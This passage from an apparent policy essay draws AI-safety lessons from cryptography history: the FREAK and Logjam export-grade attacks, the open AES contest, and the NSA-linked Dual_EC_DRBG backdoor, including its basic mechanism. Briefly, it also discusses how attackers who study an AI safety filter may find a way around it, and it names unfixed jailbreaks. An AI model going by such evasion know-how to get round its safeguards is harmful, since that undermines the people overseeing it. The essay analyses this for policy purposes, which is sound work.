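In the first attack, FREAK, someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made some browsers accept it although they had not asked for it. The attacker could break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Many websites reused the same key for long periods, so breaking one key could expose many visitors' connections. The vulnerable sites included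 those of the White House, the FBI and the NSA.

The second attack, Logjam, exploited a weakness in the rules for setting up a connection, so even a browser that followed them correctly could be at risk. Many websites relied on the same few large primes, and after about a week of calculation on one of these primes, researchers could break individual export-grade connections that used it in around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

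There is little public evidence that criminals used either attack, and software makers share the blame because they could have removed the old settings years earlier. But a rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption left a weakness that attackers could use against people in the United States. Something similar could happen if American companies sold foreigners AI agents with weaker safeguards, since those agents could still act on American websites and networks.

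### An open contest and a tainted standard

In 1997 NIST began looking to replace the American government's 56-bit encryption standard. The agency could not force private companies to use the new standard, and many cryptographers suspected that the NSA influenced NIST's work. NIST therefore held a public contest, open to foreigners, to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

Designers from 12 countries submitted 15 ciphers, explained their choices in public and tried to break one another's work. Cryptographers found successful attacks on five of them. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which anyone could use for free. In 2003 the US government approved it for its own classified information. Outsiders had good reason to trust the result because they could examine every candidate, and the United States got a better standard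 by letting them compete.

A few years later the NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. NIST and the International Organization for Standardization both adopted it, although some cryptographers objected that it was slow and oddly designed.

The method uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step it takes a secret number *s*, derives its output from *s* × Q and the next secret number from *s* × P. Whoever chose the points could know a hidden number *e* for which P = *e* × Q. That person could recover *s* × Q from the output with a little guesswork, multiply it by *e* to get *s* × P, and predict every later "random" number. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST withdrew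 it the next year.

The damage spread beyond the NSA's own targets. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that an intruder had tampered with its products. The intruder had replaced Juniper's Q point, apparently with one whose hidden number they knew, and could decrypt customers' traffic.

Allies also became more suspicious. In 2017 experts from countries including Germany and Japan resisted two other NSA ciphers in the international standards body, partly because they feared the agency knew how to break them. Allies could come to distrust a government's AI evaluation tools in the same way. Foreign institutes are more likely to trust a tool such as Inspect, whose code they can read, than one they have to accept on an agency's word.

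### Which AI safety work resembles encryption

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It also protects criminals and foreign armies, so the United States lost some intelligence by sharing it. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities carry a further risk because they may contain instructions for making a weapon, while a published cipher does not contain instructions for attacking a bank. The October 2000 rule made a similar distinction when it eased exports of encryption but not of code-breaking products.

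Tools for protecting model weights from theft, checking claims about a model, or running and scoring harmless tests resemble encryption. The case for sharing them is strong, because outsiders can find their faults and few of them help an attacker. Filters that block dangerous requests only partly resemble encryption. A good cipher stays secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key, but an attacker who can study a filter may find a way around it.

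Expert answers to weapons questions, prompts that bring out a model's hacking ability, and unfixed jailbreaks are more like code-breaking tools. Even here, the AES contest shows that publishing attacks can be useful before people depend on a system, and researchers could do the same with prototype safeguards.

Alignment methods are harder to classify, because some could also help a rival's army. Encryption posed the same problem, and the United States responded by easing controls on commercial encryption while keeping military versions on the Munitions List. It could similarly exempt general alignment methods from controls while restricting their detailed application to weapons.

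Openness also achieves less in AI than it did in cryptography. Experts could test the AES candidates on ordinary computers, and they agreed fairly well on what counted as breaking a cipher. Evaluators have no comparable way to establish that a model is safe. A Belgian evaluator also can't check an unreleased American model unless the company provides access, whereas the AES designs were published and two Belgians created the winning one.
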